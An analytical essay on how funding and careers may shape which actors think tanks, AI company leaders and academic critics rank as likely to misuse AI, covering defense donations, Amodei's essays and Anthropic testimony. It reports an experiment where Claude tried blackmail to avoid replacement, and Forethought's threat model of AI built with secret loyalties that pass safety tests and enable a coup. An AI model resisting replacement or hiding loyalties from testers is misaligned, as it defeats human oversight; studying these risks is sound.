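Many defense-linked analysts work at think tanks that take donations from defense contractors. The fullest public count of those donations is in *Big Ideas and Big Money*, by the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank that campaigns against what it calls an overly militarized American foreign policy. Its researchers searched the annual reports and donor lists of 50 leading US think tanks for gifts from the 100 largest defense companies and nine other contractors. When a think tank reported a donation only as a range, they counted the lowest figure.

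They found at least $34.7 million for 2019–2023. The Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) together received 60 percent of it. The 2026 update, announced in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, covers 75 think tanks and the year 2024.

| Recipient | Total, 2019–2023 | Average per year | 2024 |
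|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $10.2 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| CNAS | $6.6 million | $1.3 million | $1.4 million |
| CSIS | $4.1 million | $0.8 million | outside the top three |
| All think tanks tracked | $34.7 million | $6.9 million | $7 million |

These sums are small beside the budgets of the biggest think tanks. The Council on Foreign Relations alone had revenue of $107 million in 2023, more than fifteen times what contractors gave all 50 think tanks in an average year. But a gift's share of the budget is a better measure of dependence than its size. CNAS's $1.3 million a year would be about 1 percent of a budget as large as the Council's, and 13 percent of a $10 million one. The Quincy Institute says it could not work out the share for most think tanks, because so many publish only ranges or no amounts. A modest gift can also matter a great deal to the one program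 it pays for.

The true total is higher, because 18 of the 50 think tanks disclosed no donors, and about 40 percent of the 75 in the update disclose none. The total also depends on definitions. In an earlier Quincy count, contractors gave CSIS at least $2.2 million in one year, more than half of what the tracker shows for five years.

The US government gave the 50 think tanks much more, at least $1.49 billion, but more than $1.4 billion of that went to the RAND Corporation, which runs research centers for federal agencies. RAND refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. This policy protects it from arms makers' influence but doesn't reduce its dependence on the Pentagon.

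Foreign governments gave the 50 think tanks more than $110 million, about three times as much as the contractors did. In one case described by the Quincy Institute, CNAS received $250,000 of such money in 2016 for a private report on whether the United Arab Emirates should join an arms-control arrangement that was an obstacle to its buying drones. The Emirati ambassador praised the report. According to the institute, cases this direct are rare, and think tanks much more often favor some perspectives and filter out others.

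In 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a single contract worth $500 million, about fourteen times the total that contractors gave the 50 think tanks over five years. When an author runs a contractor, the contracts matter much more than the donations.

### Think tanks in the Ukraine debate

Donations to think tanks could influence public debate without changing anyone's opinion if journalists mostly quote the think tanks that receive them. The Quincy Institute tested this in its 2023 paper *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*. It counted mentions of 33 foreign policy think tanks in *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* articles about US military support for Ukraine, published from March 2022 to January 2023. It then checked which of the think tanks took money from the Pentagon or its contractors.

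| Think tanks | Number | Mentions | Mentions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| With defense money | 21 | 1,064 | 50.7 |
| Without defense money | 6 | 147 | 24.5 |
| Donors not disclosed | 6 | 36 | 6.0 |

Think tanks with defense money received 85 percent of the mentions, over seven times as many as those without. But 21 of the 27 think tanks with known donors took defense money, so they would have received 78 percent of the mentions if journalists had picked among the 27 at random. On average, a think tank with defense money received about twice as many mentions as one without.

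Even that depends on how the institute classified a few think tanks. It counted a think tank as funded if contractors gave it any money, so the Carnegie Endowment is in the funded group although contractors supply less than 1 percent of its income. Moving Carnegie's 109 mentions to the other group changes the averages to about 48 for funded think tanks and 37 for unfunded ones. CNAS received large donations but had only 47 mentions. Human Rights Watch, which was mostly documenting war crimes, accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions of unfunded think tanks.

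The institute also read recent publications and press comments from some of the think tanks. Those with substantial defense funding often called for more weapons, while Carnegie and Human Rights Watch did not. But Human Rights Watch doesn't specialize in military analysis, so the fact that it didn't call for arms deliveries shows little about what a military analyst would say without contractors' money. Journalists may also quote CSIS because it employs people who know about artillery.

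The brief says that it establishes a correlation, not a cause. It is also about Ukraine, so it doesn't measure whether the same money makes analysts more likely to rank China above a US president or an AI company. A closer test would compare how often military specialists at funded and unfunded think tanks name each of these actors when they write about AI.

### Secrets, remits, clients and careers

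Analysts may focus on foreign threats even if they don't know who funds their work. Defense ministries exist largely to deal with such threats, and their employees mostly study foreign states. Schmidt gave his 2023 testimony to a committee with the Chinese Communist Party in its name. Congress had already chosen the subject, so no witness had to decide whether China or a domestic actor was the greater danger. Readers may mistake an honest, well-supported answer to a question about China for a ranking of everyone who might use AI to concentrate power.

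Access to secret evidence also draws these analysts' attention to China. Intelligence agencies collect mainly on foreign governments, so a security clearance gives an analyst far more private information about the Chinese government than about the White House or an AI company's board. Such an analyst may know more about China than any outside critic and still have a lopsided picture of who is dangerous. Analysts with clearances also have something to lose, because many defense jobs require one.

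Some evidence on China can be checked. *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points to a study of the Chinese military's use of AI based on 2,857 contract award notices published in 2023 and 2024. Another researcher could recount the same notices, whatever they thought of CSET's funders.

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon has little to gain from a report on how a president might turn that AI against Americans, whereas a report on China's plans may help sales. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, whose work the Quincy Institute describes, interviewed current and former staff of think tanks that work on nuclear weapons. Nearly all of the analysts said they censored themselves to avoid alienating funders, though outright censorship was uncommon. One grant manager said recipients know they might lose the next grant if their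 work is "very disloyal". The interviews are good evidence that self-censorship happens, but they do not show how much of it comes from defense money, because all 45 think tanks in the sample had funding from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in nuclear weapons.

An author's career can have a similar effect even without any payment to their current employer. Michèle Flournoy was a senior Pentagon official before she led CNAS, and Robert Work was deputy secretary of defense before he joined the AI commission. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists both as board members of SCSP, the think tank Schmidt founded when the commission closed. Fortune (2025) reports that Schmidt remains its chair and main funder. At least a dozen of the commission's staff also moved to SCSP.

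People who move this way bring expertise that universities often lack. They also bring shared assumptions, and anyone who hopes to return to government has a reason not to describe it as likely to become tyrannical. No published figures show how often this incentive changes what people write.

### The charge of hawkishness

The Quincy Institute's *Who's Funding DC's Pro-War Think Tanks?*, written by a Quincy employee, makes the charge most directly. It argues that Washington's experts keep repeating that America must beat China at AI or put the world's freedom at risk, and that they agree partly because of the companies that profit from military spending. The charge combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that the experts overstate what China is likely to do. The other is that their warnings make an arms race worse, which could be true even if the warnings were accurate.

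Hendrycks and colleagues explain how the second could happen. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red", and officials who feel the same way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. Suppose an official can either rush an AI project or lose the race to China for certain. Rushing wins the race unless it ends in catastrophe, so it looks worthwhile whenever

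chance of catastrophe < harm of losing ÷ harm of catastrophe.

An American official who thinks losing to China is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe will accept up to a 10 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid losing. If an analyst persuades the official that losing is half as bad, the limit rises to 50 percent. Chinese officials can make the same calculation about America, so exaggerating the harm of losing in either country raises the danger for everybody.

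Critics also say that authors cite China to block regulation. Some of Schmidt's statements fit this criticism. In December 2021 he argued that the government should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, because China was not slowing down. When researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in developing new AI models in 2023, he said a pause would simply benefit China. But in 2025 he put his name to a paper that criticizes people who oppose all requirements on AI companies for fear of letting China win. On this point, his published position moved away from what AI investors might be expected to want.

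The evidence about Chinese surveillance does not depend on who pays defense-linked authors, which gives them a strong reply to the claim that they exaggerate. Their critics report some of this evidence themselves. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog with no stake in drone sales, agrees with Schmidt on some of the facts in an article attacking him. The article describes a Chinese company whose facial recognition technology the Ministry of Public Security uses, and reports that Alibaba said its technology could pick out the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

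However, some of the warnings go beyond the facts, which show that the Chinese state uses AI to control people it already governs. Concluding that China is the most likely to dominate other countries with AI requires further evidence about its aims abroad and its chances of success, and funding could still affect how confidently an author judges those aims and chances.

Another reply is that funders may back people who already agreed with them, as in industrial selection. The Quincy Institute accepts this possibility in its brief. If so, individual analysts would not have changed their views for money, but the critics' complaint about the debate as a whole would still apply.

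### The Quincy Institute's own position

The Quincy Institute deserves the same scrutiny. NationofChange's *Report shows how military industrial complex sets media narrative on Ukraine* (2023) says that its start-up money came mainly from George Soros and Charles Koch. Neither is known as an arms maker, and they support very different domestic causes, so a commercial motive seems unlikely. But the institute exists to argue for a less military foreign policy, and it is unlikely to hire many people who want a larger Pentagon budget. Its conclusions fit its mission about as closely as CSIS's calls for more munitions fit its donors' interests.

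The Quincy Institute's wording also changes with the audience. In the brief on the tracker, its researchers write that none of the data implies causation. In the press release for the 2026 update, the institute suggests that the same kind of data "might explain" why so many think tanks supported the war against Iran. The brief's position is better supported, since the press release offers no new test of cause and effect.

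None of this makes the institute's totals wrong. It gives the sources of its figures and counts the lower end of each range, and anyone can compare the totals with the published donor lists. Readers have more reason to be wary of choices that favored the institute's case, such as counting Carnegie as defense-funded.

### Warnings about the US government

Some defense-linked authors do warn about American conduct, so defense money and defense careers don't prevent all criticism of Washington. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an American Manhattan Project as likely to end in extreme escalation. It also quotes Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report on how militaries that pursue technological superiority may lose control of what they build. CNAS, the second-largest recipient of contractors' money in the tracker, published that report.

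Both texts warn that the US government might be reckless, which is easier for a defense client to hear than a warning that it might turn on its own citizens. A defense official can accept that a project is dangerous and pay for better safeguards. But an analyst who described how a president could use military AI to stay in office would be naming the client's commander in chief as a threat. Such a warning from an analyst with a Pentagon contract would be much stronger evidence that the analyst was free to name anyone.

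## AI companies, the researchers they pay, and the charge of self-exemption

Self-exemption is the charge that an author ranks their own employer, funder or country lower than the evidence warrants. Amodei's list of four groups that might use AI to concentrate power is an obvious place to test it, because he is the chief executive of an AI company and he puts AI companies last, after three kinds of government. His warning about AI companies includes himself, so he has a more direct stake than a defense analyst who may offend a client by warning about an American president. Amodei may have put companies fourth because he runs one, or because the three kinds of government really are more dangerous.

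### Amodei's list

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines AI systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies. He worries about whoever has the most access to such systems, starts with the most political power, or has a history of repression, and then lists four groups.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strength in AI, autocratic rule and the use of AI for surveillance. China is second only to the United States in AI, and he thinks it is the country most likely to take the lead. Its government has already used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs. Amodei says he feels no animus toward China and expects the Chinese people to suffer most.

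Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second. He wants them to have military AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But AI tools need only a few operators, so a government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning the army or the intelligence services on the public. He says some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, but doesn't name the countries.

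Other non-democratic countries with large data centers rank third. Most have no company that can build leading models, but their governments could seize a data center and use the AI running there.

Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. They control data centers, train the models and know the most about using them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

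### Whether the criteria produce the order

Amodei's own descriptions give roughly this picture:

| Group | Access to AI | Political power | History of repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States | Runs an autocratic state | Extensive, and already involves AI |
| Democracies competitive in AI | Include the world leader | Run states, within legal limits | Safeguards exist, but some are eroding |
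| Other non-democracies with data centers | Could run leading models but not build them | Run states with fewer limits | Mostly milder than China's |
| AI companies | Build and run the leading models | Lack a state's powers | None mentioned |

No group outranks the one below it on all three criteria, so the order depends on how much each criterion counts. If access to AI counts most, the companies move up from last place because they build the models. Democracies drop below the smaller autocracies if a history of repression counts most. Amodei's order holds only if access counts enough to keep democracies second, but not enough to lift companies above countries that merely host data centers.

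Some weights produce that result, so the list is coherent. But Amodei doesn't say what his weights are, and he joins the criteria with "or", which would let a company qualify on access alone. China ranks first under most reasonable weights, but the order of the bottom two depends much more on which weights are chosen. A government that wants to misuse a foreign-owned data center must first seize it and get control of the models, whereas a company already has both.

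Amodei also treats the law differently for companies and democracies. He worries less about companies partly because much of what they would need to do is illegal, but he warns that AI could help a democratic government get around the law because so few people would have to cooperate. A company head with obedient AI systems would also need fewer people to cooperate, and fewer employees could report a crime.

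The list also leaves out one way for companies to gain power that Amodei describes later in the essay. He fears that a small group could become so rich that it controls government policy, while ordinary people lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chip makers and related firms earning about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions.

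Amodei worries that this is already starting to happen, but he discusses it as an economic problem and doesn't rank it against the others. He describes the danger at length and suggests a tax that could target AI companies, so it is hard to accuse him of hiding it. Still, anyone who reads only the list will get a milder view of AI companies than he holds.

### The June 2026 essay

Five months later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither governments nor companies could safely be fully entrusted with AI, and that each needed checks. He cited the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. He gave no ranking, but this puts companies closer to governments than the January list did. He was no softer on China, asking for tighter controls on chip exports and for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

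His remedies for the two dangers are uneven. For governments, he has four specific proposals:

- make autonomous weapons answer to courts and other lawful oversight, perhaps through an off switch
- ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home
- stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance
- give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's

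For companies, he recommends more separation of powers. His example is Anthropic's existing Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he describes as an independent check that holds the company to its mission.

He also points to regulation, and he asks for much more than he did in January, when he mainly wanted companies to disclose their safety practices. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block a model it judged too dangerous. But the tests would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Testers would not check whether a company had built a model to serve its own chief executive.

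This omission is better evidence of self-exemption than fourth place in the January list, because it concerns what the law would require of Anthropic. An innocent explanation is that Amodei wants to confine the government's blocking power to a few definite risks so that officials can't use it to punish companies they dislike. But a narrow fifth test for hidden loyalties would fit that aim, if anyone can devise a reliable one.

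### Anthropic's testimony to Congress

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also described the danger to Congress, which funds some of the company's customers. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that AI built in authoritarian countries would be inescapably authoritarian, whatever the people building it wanted. He recommended stronger controls on chip exports, more government testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially in intelligence.

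The last recommendation would bring Anthropic business. Clark wanted agencies to buy directly from AI developers and to approve whole families of models at once, so that each update would not need a new review. He also proposed what amounted to an AI assistant for every federal worker. He said all 18 US intelligence agencies already had the company's Claude Gov models, which refused fewer requests involving classified material.

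The committee had asked about China, so it isn't surprising that Clark did not discuss a power grab in Washington. But he brought up government purchasing without suggesting any limits on how agencies could use the models on Americans. Seven months later, in a public essay, Amodei put democratic governments second on his list and called AI for domestic mass surveillance a "bright red" line. Anthropic had not included that warning about the government in its testimony to lawmakers.

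Clark supported his case against Chinese AI with Anthropic's own tests. An updated R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, refused to answer 4 of 24 biological weapons questions that experts considered concerning, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic argued that such tests should stay private so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't check the result. Clark did ask the government to develop its own tests, which would allow an independent comparison.

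Clark also volunteered facts that did not help Anthropic. R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one weapons test, and in an experiment Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly, then told the committee that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The same limit would apply in any foreign country, and it doesn't show that Chinese developers would fail to manage the risk themselves.

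Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important thing the United States could control in its contest with China (*Statement for the Record*, 2025). He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that their makers probably produced about a hundred times as many. He also complained that Chinese developers were training their models to imitate American ones, which saved them much of the cost.

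Anthropic competes with those developers, and export controls make it harder for them to catch up. The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Chhabra also urged the government to use the best technology from all the leading American AI companies in defense and intelligence, and to keep several suppliers competing. Ranking China first therefore supports policies that weaken Anthropic's rivals and bring it more government customers.

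### What Anthropic gave up

Some of the company's decisions cost it money. In September 2025, it extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in China or another restricted country. Chhabra said that no other leading AI company had gone so far. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, which outsiders cannot confirm. The ban may also have helped the company's business in Washington by supporting its claim to put national security first.

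A dispute with the US Department of Defense early in 2026 is more informative. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When Amodei refused to yield, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This also threatened the company's business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

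Both limits follow from the January essay, in which Amodei rejected domestic mass surveillance and urged great caution about autonomous weapons. He evidently meant his warning about democratic governments, because the company accepted a serious loss rather than drop the limits. But the dispute is poor evidence that he ranks companies fairly. Anthropic was insisting on its right to decide what an elected government could do with AI, and someone who fears AI companies could object to that too.

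Amodei has weakened the argument that candor has hurt Anthropic. In January, he wrote that people had advised the company to stop criticizing government policy on AI, but that its valuation had risen more than sixfold during the year it had been voicing that criticism. The rise suggests that speaking out had not hurt the company much before the Pentagon dispute, though it doesn't show that the criticism helped.

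Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has the opposite interest in China because export controls close off a huge market to it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025. He also argued that China's military would not rely on American chips. Amodei rejects the related argument that selling chips abroad helps America win by spreading its technology. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

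Each man's opinion of the Chinese threat suits his company, just as the reviews of sweeteners suited their sponsors, but that doesn't show which of them is right about chips. The companies' financial interests also overlap, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. When Amodei attacked chip sales two months later, he was helping his company against Chinese rivals but also criticizing the business of one of its investors.

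### The Forethought report

Forethought's 2025 report names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. Forethought doesn't rank the three groups overall, but it considers leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk for one method, building AI systems with secret loyalties.

A chief executive who has replaced employees with obedient AI systems might carry out such a plot without anyone else knowing. The executive orders those systems to build a new generation that secretly serves the executive but passes every safety test. That generation builds the next one in the same way. Eventually the army buys robots or drones that run on AI from this line, and they turn on the government when the executive gives the order.

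This directly challenges Amodei's reason for putting companies fourth. If a state buys a company's AI for its army, the company's leader can use the state's infrastructure without having built any. Most of the preparation would take place inside the company, where outsiders are unlikely to see it.

The plotter would not need to control the whole army. On the AI-risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the report's co-author Tom Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will. The plotters might seize a radio station and announce they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, the remaining units fall into line. Davidson thought secret control of 10 percent of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

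He also acknowledged that armies will probably use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, and that a company may find it too hard to plant the same loyalty in all of them. Military contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and officials already look for Chinese interference. If these checks work, Amodei is right to worry more about people who command armies openly.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that a leader would do something really egregious, or that the plan would work. He suggested roughly 40 percent for each of these two steps:

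0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16 percent

That was close enough for him to keep "about 10 percent" as a rough figure. During the interview, he noticed that a coup could come through either a company head or a president, so perhaps he should add the two risks. If each were 10 percent and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19 percent, nearly double his estimate.

Davidson gave no number for China and Russia, but said that both were at "very large risk" because their leaders already have most of the power they would need. He concentrates on the United States because he considers it the most important case. According to Forethought's report, whoever seizes the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate the world. So Davidson and Amodei disagree less about China than their published rankings suggest. They disagree mainly about how dangerous company leaders are.

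### Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic

Davidson and his co-author Lukas Finnveden did most of the research for the report while working for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it listed Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors.

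The personal ties are even older. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It disclosed in its public record of the grant that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was its technical adviser and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, who married Daniela, joined the company in 2025, and Forethought's report thanks him for his comments.

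Davidson and Finnveden were linked to an AI company when they did the research, because their employer's main donor had a stake in Anthropic. They still put AI company leaders among the people most likely to seize power. If money determined rankings, they would have left those leaders out or put them near the bottom.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, whose lead author's center also relied on Open Philanthropy, left out the danger from the heads of domestic companies. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups, so no one could have predicted from that funding alone which would name company leaders. Two reports are a tiny sample, but they show that Open Philanthropy's funding does not always protect AI companies.

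A weaker claim about the influence of money is still defensible. Forethought names a type of leader, which is easier for a funder to accept than an accusation against Anthropic. Some of its advice also suits companies like Anthropic. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and warns against merging all advanced AI work into one central project, which could put private developers out of business or under government control.

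Other recommendations would be expensive or unwelcome for AI companies, and a company would be very unlikely to commission them to protect its chief executive. Forethought wants outside experts to check models for secret loyalties and companies to reveal how they use their most powerful systems. It also wants security measures that could stop a company's own senior executives. It admits that many of its security proposals could slow work down or create legal risks.

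Funding may affect who writes about the subject more than how they rank the threats. Forethought considers it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years, and Amodei expects it even sooner. A funder who shares this outlook will naturally support researchers who take it seriously, which is an example of industrial selection (funding people who already hold convenient views). Those researchers can disagree about whether a president or a company head is more dangerous, but people who think such AI is decades away may never publish a ranking.

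### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry or company gets the government to make rules that serve its own interests. Sacks said Anthropic was largely to blame for a rush of state laws that was hurting startups.

Rules can protect a large company even when they apply equally to its smaller rivals. Suppose testing a model costs $5 million. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million. If the smaller company gives up, the larger one has one less competitor, which it may consider worth the $5 million.

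Amodei gave a good answer to part of this in January, when he pointed out that the California and New York laws Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they place no burden on a typical start-up. His later proposal, which Anthropic plans to back with substantial funds, is more vulnerable to the charge. It would require testing for any model above a certain level of computing power, and a well-funded newcomer could cross that threshold before it had much revenue.

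Sacks was not neutral, since he is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies and he served an administration that opposed most AI regulation. Even if he was right about Anthropic's motives, regulatory capture would not explain all of Amodei's list. A company that wanted rules to keep out small rivals could get them by warning about terrorists or runaway AI. It would not need to tell the public that democratic governments might use AI against their own citizens, and doing so would risk angering the officials who write the rules.

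### Nationalism and profit

Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, made a different charge in its article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*. He accused Amodei of promoting an arms race with China that would be very profitable for Anthropic. His main argument, which does not depend on the profits, is that Amodei confuses autocracy, a matter of how a country governs its own people, with aggression toward other countries.

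Robinson also says that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robinson would rather strengthen international institutions, and objects that Amodei never mentions the United Nations.

He is right about the evidence in the January list. Amodei justifies ranking China first mainly by citing its domestic surveillance and treatment of the Uyghurs, along with propaganda, some of which reaches other countries. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei explains why other countries should worry. A state with far better AI could outwit its rivals in every field, and its lead might grow as each generation of AI helped to build the next. But this argument is about what any leading state could do, including the United States, and doesn't show that China is especially likely to do it.

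Amodei would presumably reply that the consequences of trusting an autocracy are too serious to wait for proof. He doubts that most international agreements on AI would work because he sees no way to enforce them, though he thinks one on biological weapons might. In June, he suggested that his coalition of democracies could gradually admit other countries, ideally the whole world. Robinson would probably still see a bloc that withholds chips from China as part of the arms race.

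The charge that Amodei's nationalism is profitable is only partly convincing. Anthropic does benefit from government contracts and weaker Chinese rivals, but it gave up Chinese customers and then risked its military business over limits on how its AI could be used. Robinson's politics also made him unlikely to approve of Amodei's plan, since he writes that he fears AI less than the people developing it, who believe in capitalism and nationalism. His distinction between autocracy and aggression is still sound.

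The news site Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The remark describes his situation fairly, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the essay in his AI newsletter (*On The Adolescence of Technology*) and found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. This consistency makes it less likely that Amodei invented his fears to suit the moment, but it can't rule out a lasting influence from his job, because he has led Anthropic since 2021. A better test would compare the essay with what he wrote about China and AI companies before he ran one.

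### Names that go missing

Self-exemption is hardest to detect when an author stops naming who might seize power. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson said that talking explicitly about coups by company leaders helps researchers think clearly, but that in many settings it sounds extreme and seems to accuse individuals. He prefers the term "system integrity" for preventing secret loyalties and "checks and balances" for guarding against a coup by a head of state.

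This is reasonable advice for anyone who needs AI companies to cooperate. Engineers are more likely to accept a project presented as making a product trustworthy than one presented as guarding against their boss, and the safeguards may be identical. But the softer wording makes published work a less reliable guide to what its authors fear. An excellent company paper on system integrity could give a reader looking for a ranking no sign that its authors were worried about their own chief executive.

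## Academic critics of big tech and the charge of naivety about China

Academic critics readily name the companies and executives that company researchers prefer not to mention. They see the largest American technology firms and their owners as the main actors concentrating power. Their opponents call them naive about China and say they ignore what the Chinese state would do with AI. Few of the critics deny that the Chinese state is dangerous, but some of their recommendations make sense only if the danger is fairly small.

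### The companies and owners they name

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as the key players in AI. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic, so these newcomers depend on the larger companies they were supposed to challenge. All three authors work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017.

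Brennan and colleagues' evidence is mostly about who controls what an AI company needs, such as computing power, data, skilled staff and access to customers. They reproduce a diagram from Britain's competition regulator that places Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft along the whole supply chain, from computing power to phones and search engines. They also draw on the US antitrust case against Google. When the Justice Department sought to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. They take the offer as a sign that even a famous newcomer can't reach enough users on its own.

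This is evidence about who holds power now. It doesn't depend on AI improving much, and Brennan and colleagues call the industry a bubble that rests on flawed technology. Amodei ranks who would control AI systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners. A reader who expects such systems soon will find market shares from 2025 less informative than Brennan and colleagues do.

Brennan and colleagues also criticize the US government. In their account, both the Biden and Trump administrations promoted the industry, and federal agencies use its products on people who can't opt out. In 2022 the data company Palantir announced a five-year, $95.9 million contract to maintain a database that immigration officers use in choosing whom to arrest. In cases like this, a company and an agency concentrate power together, which a ranking that lists firms and states separately would miss. Yet Brennan and colleagues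 also rely on the government for their remedies, such as making large technology firms sell their cloud computing businesses.

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised President Biden on competition policy, also blames the big platforms in his book *The Age of Extraction*. He believes aggressive antitrust enforcement can restore widespread prosperity and democracy. A reviewer in The Nation (2026) objects that Washington now finds the companies indispensable, so it may be unwilling to restrain them.

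Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres focus on people and ideas in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper named after an acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. According to a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the people behind it centralize power while talking about safety and benefiting humanity. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its own summary, names Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz among the current and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements.

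The history of an idea is weak evidence about who will gain power from it. Who funds it is better evidence, but the donors want different things. They include Marc Andreessen, who has campaigned against AI regulation, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI's dangers. The argument is about Anglo-American movements and their donors, so it doesn't depend on any particular view of the Chinese state.

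### Who employs and funds the critics

AI Now began at New York University and became independent in 2022. It no longer takes money from corporate donors. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among AI Now's past funders. By June 2024, AI Now's money came from foundations, including Ford, Open Society and the Omidyar Network.

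Ten foundations have since formed Humanity AI, a MacArthur Foundation project that plans to spend $500 million over five years. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the pooled fund gave $500,000 each to AI Now and DAIR. The MacArthur Foundation separately gave AI Now $2 million for work on national security and AI. It wants the public to understand that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable".

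Brennan and colleagues had already made that argument in *Artificial Power*, so the new grants didn't prompt it. But the foundations may have chosen AI Now for the views it already held, which would be industrial selection by foundations instead of companies. The pooled fund also gave $500,000 to the Council on Foreign Relations, so it doesn't support only critics of big business.

Some of the foundations' money also comes from technology fortunes. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, and David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard. Critics who object that technology wealth pays for AI safety research therefore rely on technology wealth themselves, although these older fortunes depend less obviously on which AI company wins.

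Past and present jobs also matter. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her for raising discrimination at work. Her inside knowledge and her grievance could both lead her to rank companies high, but only the knowledge would make her ranking more reliable. Amba Kak, a co-author of *Artificial Power*, sits on the board of Signal, a nonprofit messaging service that competes with Meta's WhatsApp, which gives her a small interest that aligns with her conclusions.

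Robert Atkinson runs ITIF, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies. In *Anticorporate Progressivism* (2021), he claims that many progressives judge policymakers by whether they want to restrict or replace big business. If academics judge one another the same way, a scholar who ranked Beijing above big tech companies might lose allies and invitations. But Atkinson's claim is about policymakers, and academic fields differ. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what researchers can say in computer science, a field with many company ties. Criticizing companies may therefore hurt a career in computer science but help one in law or sociology.

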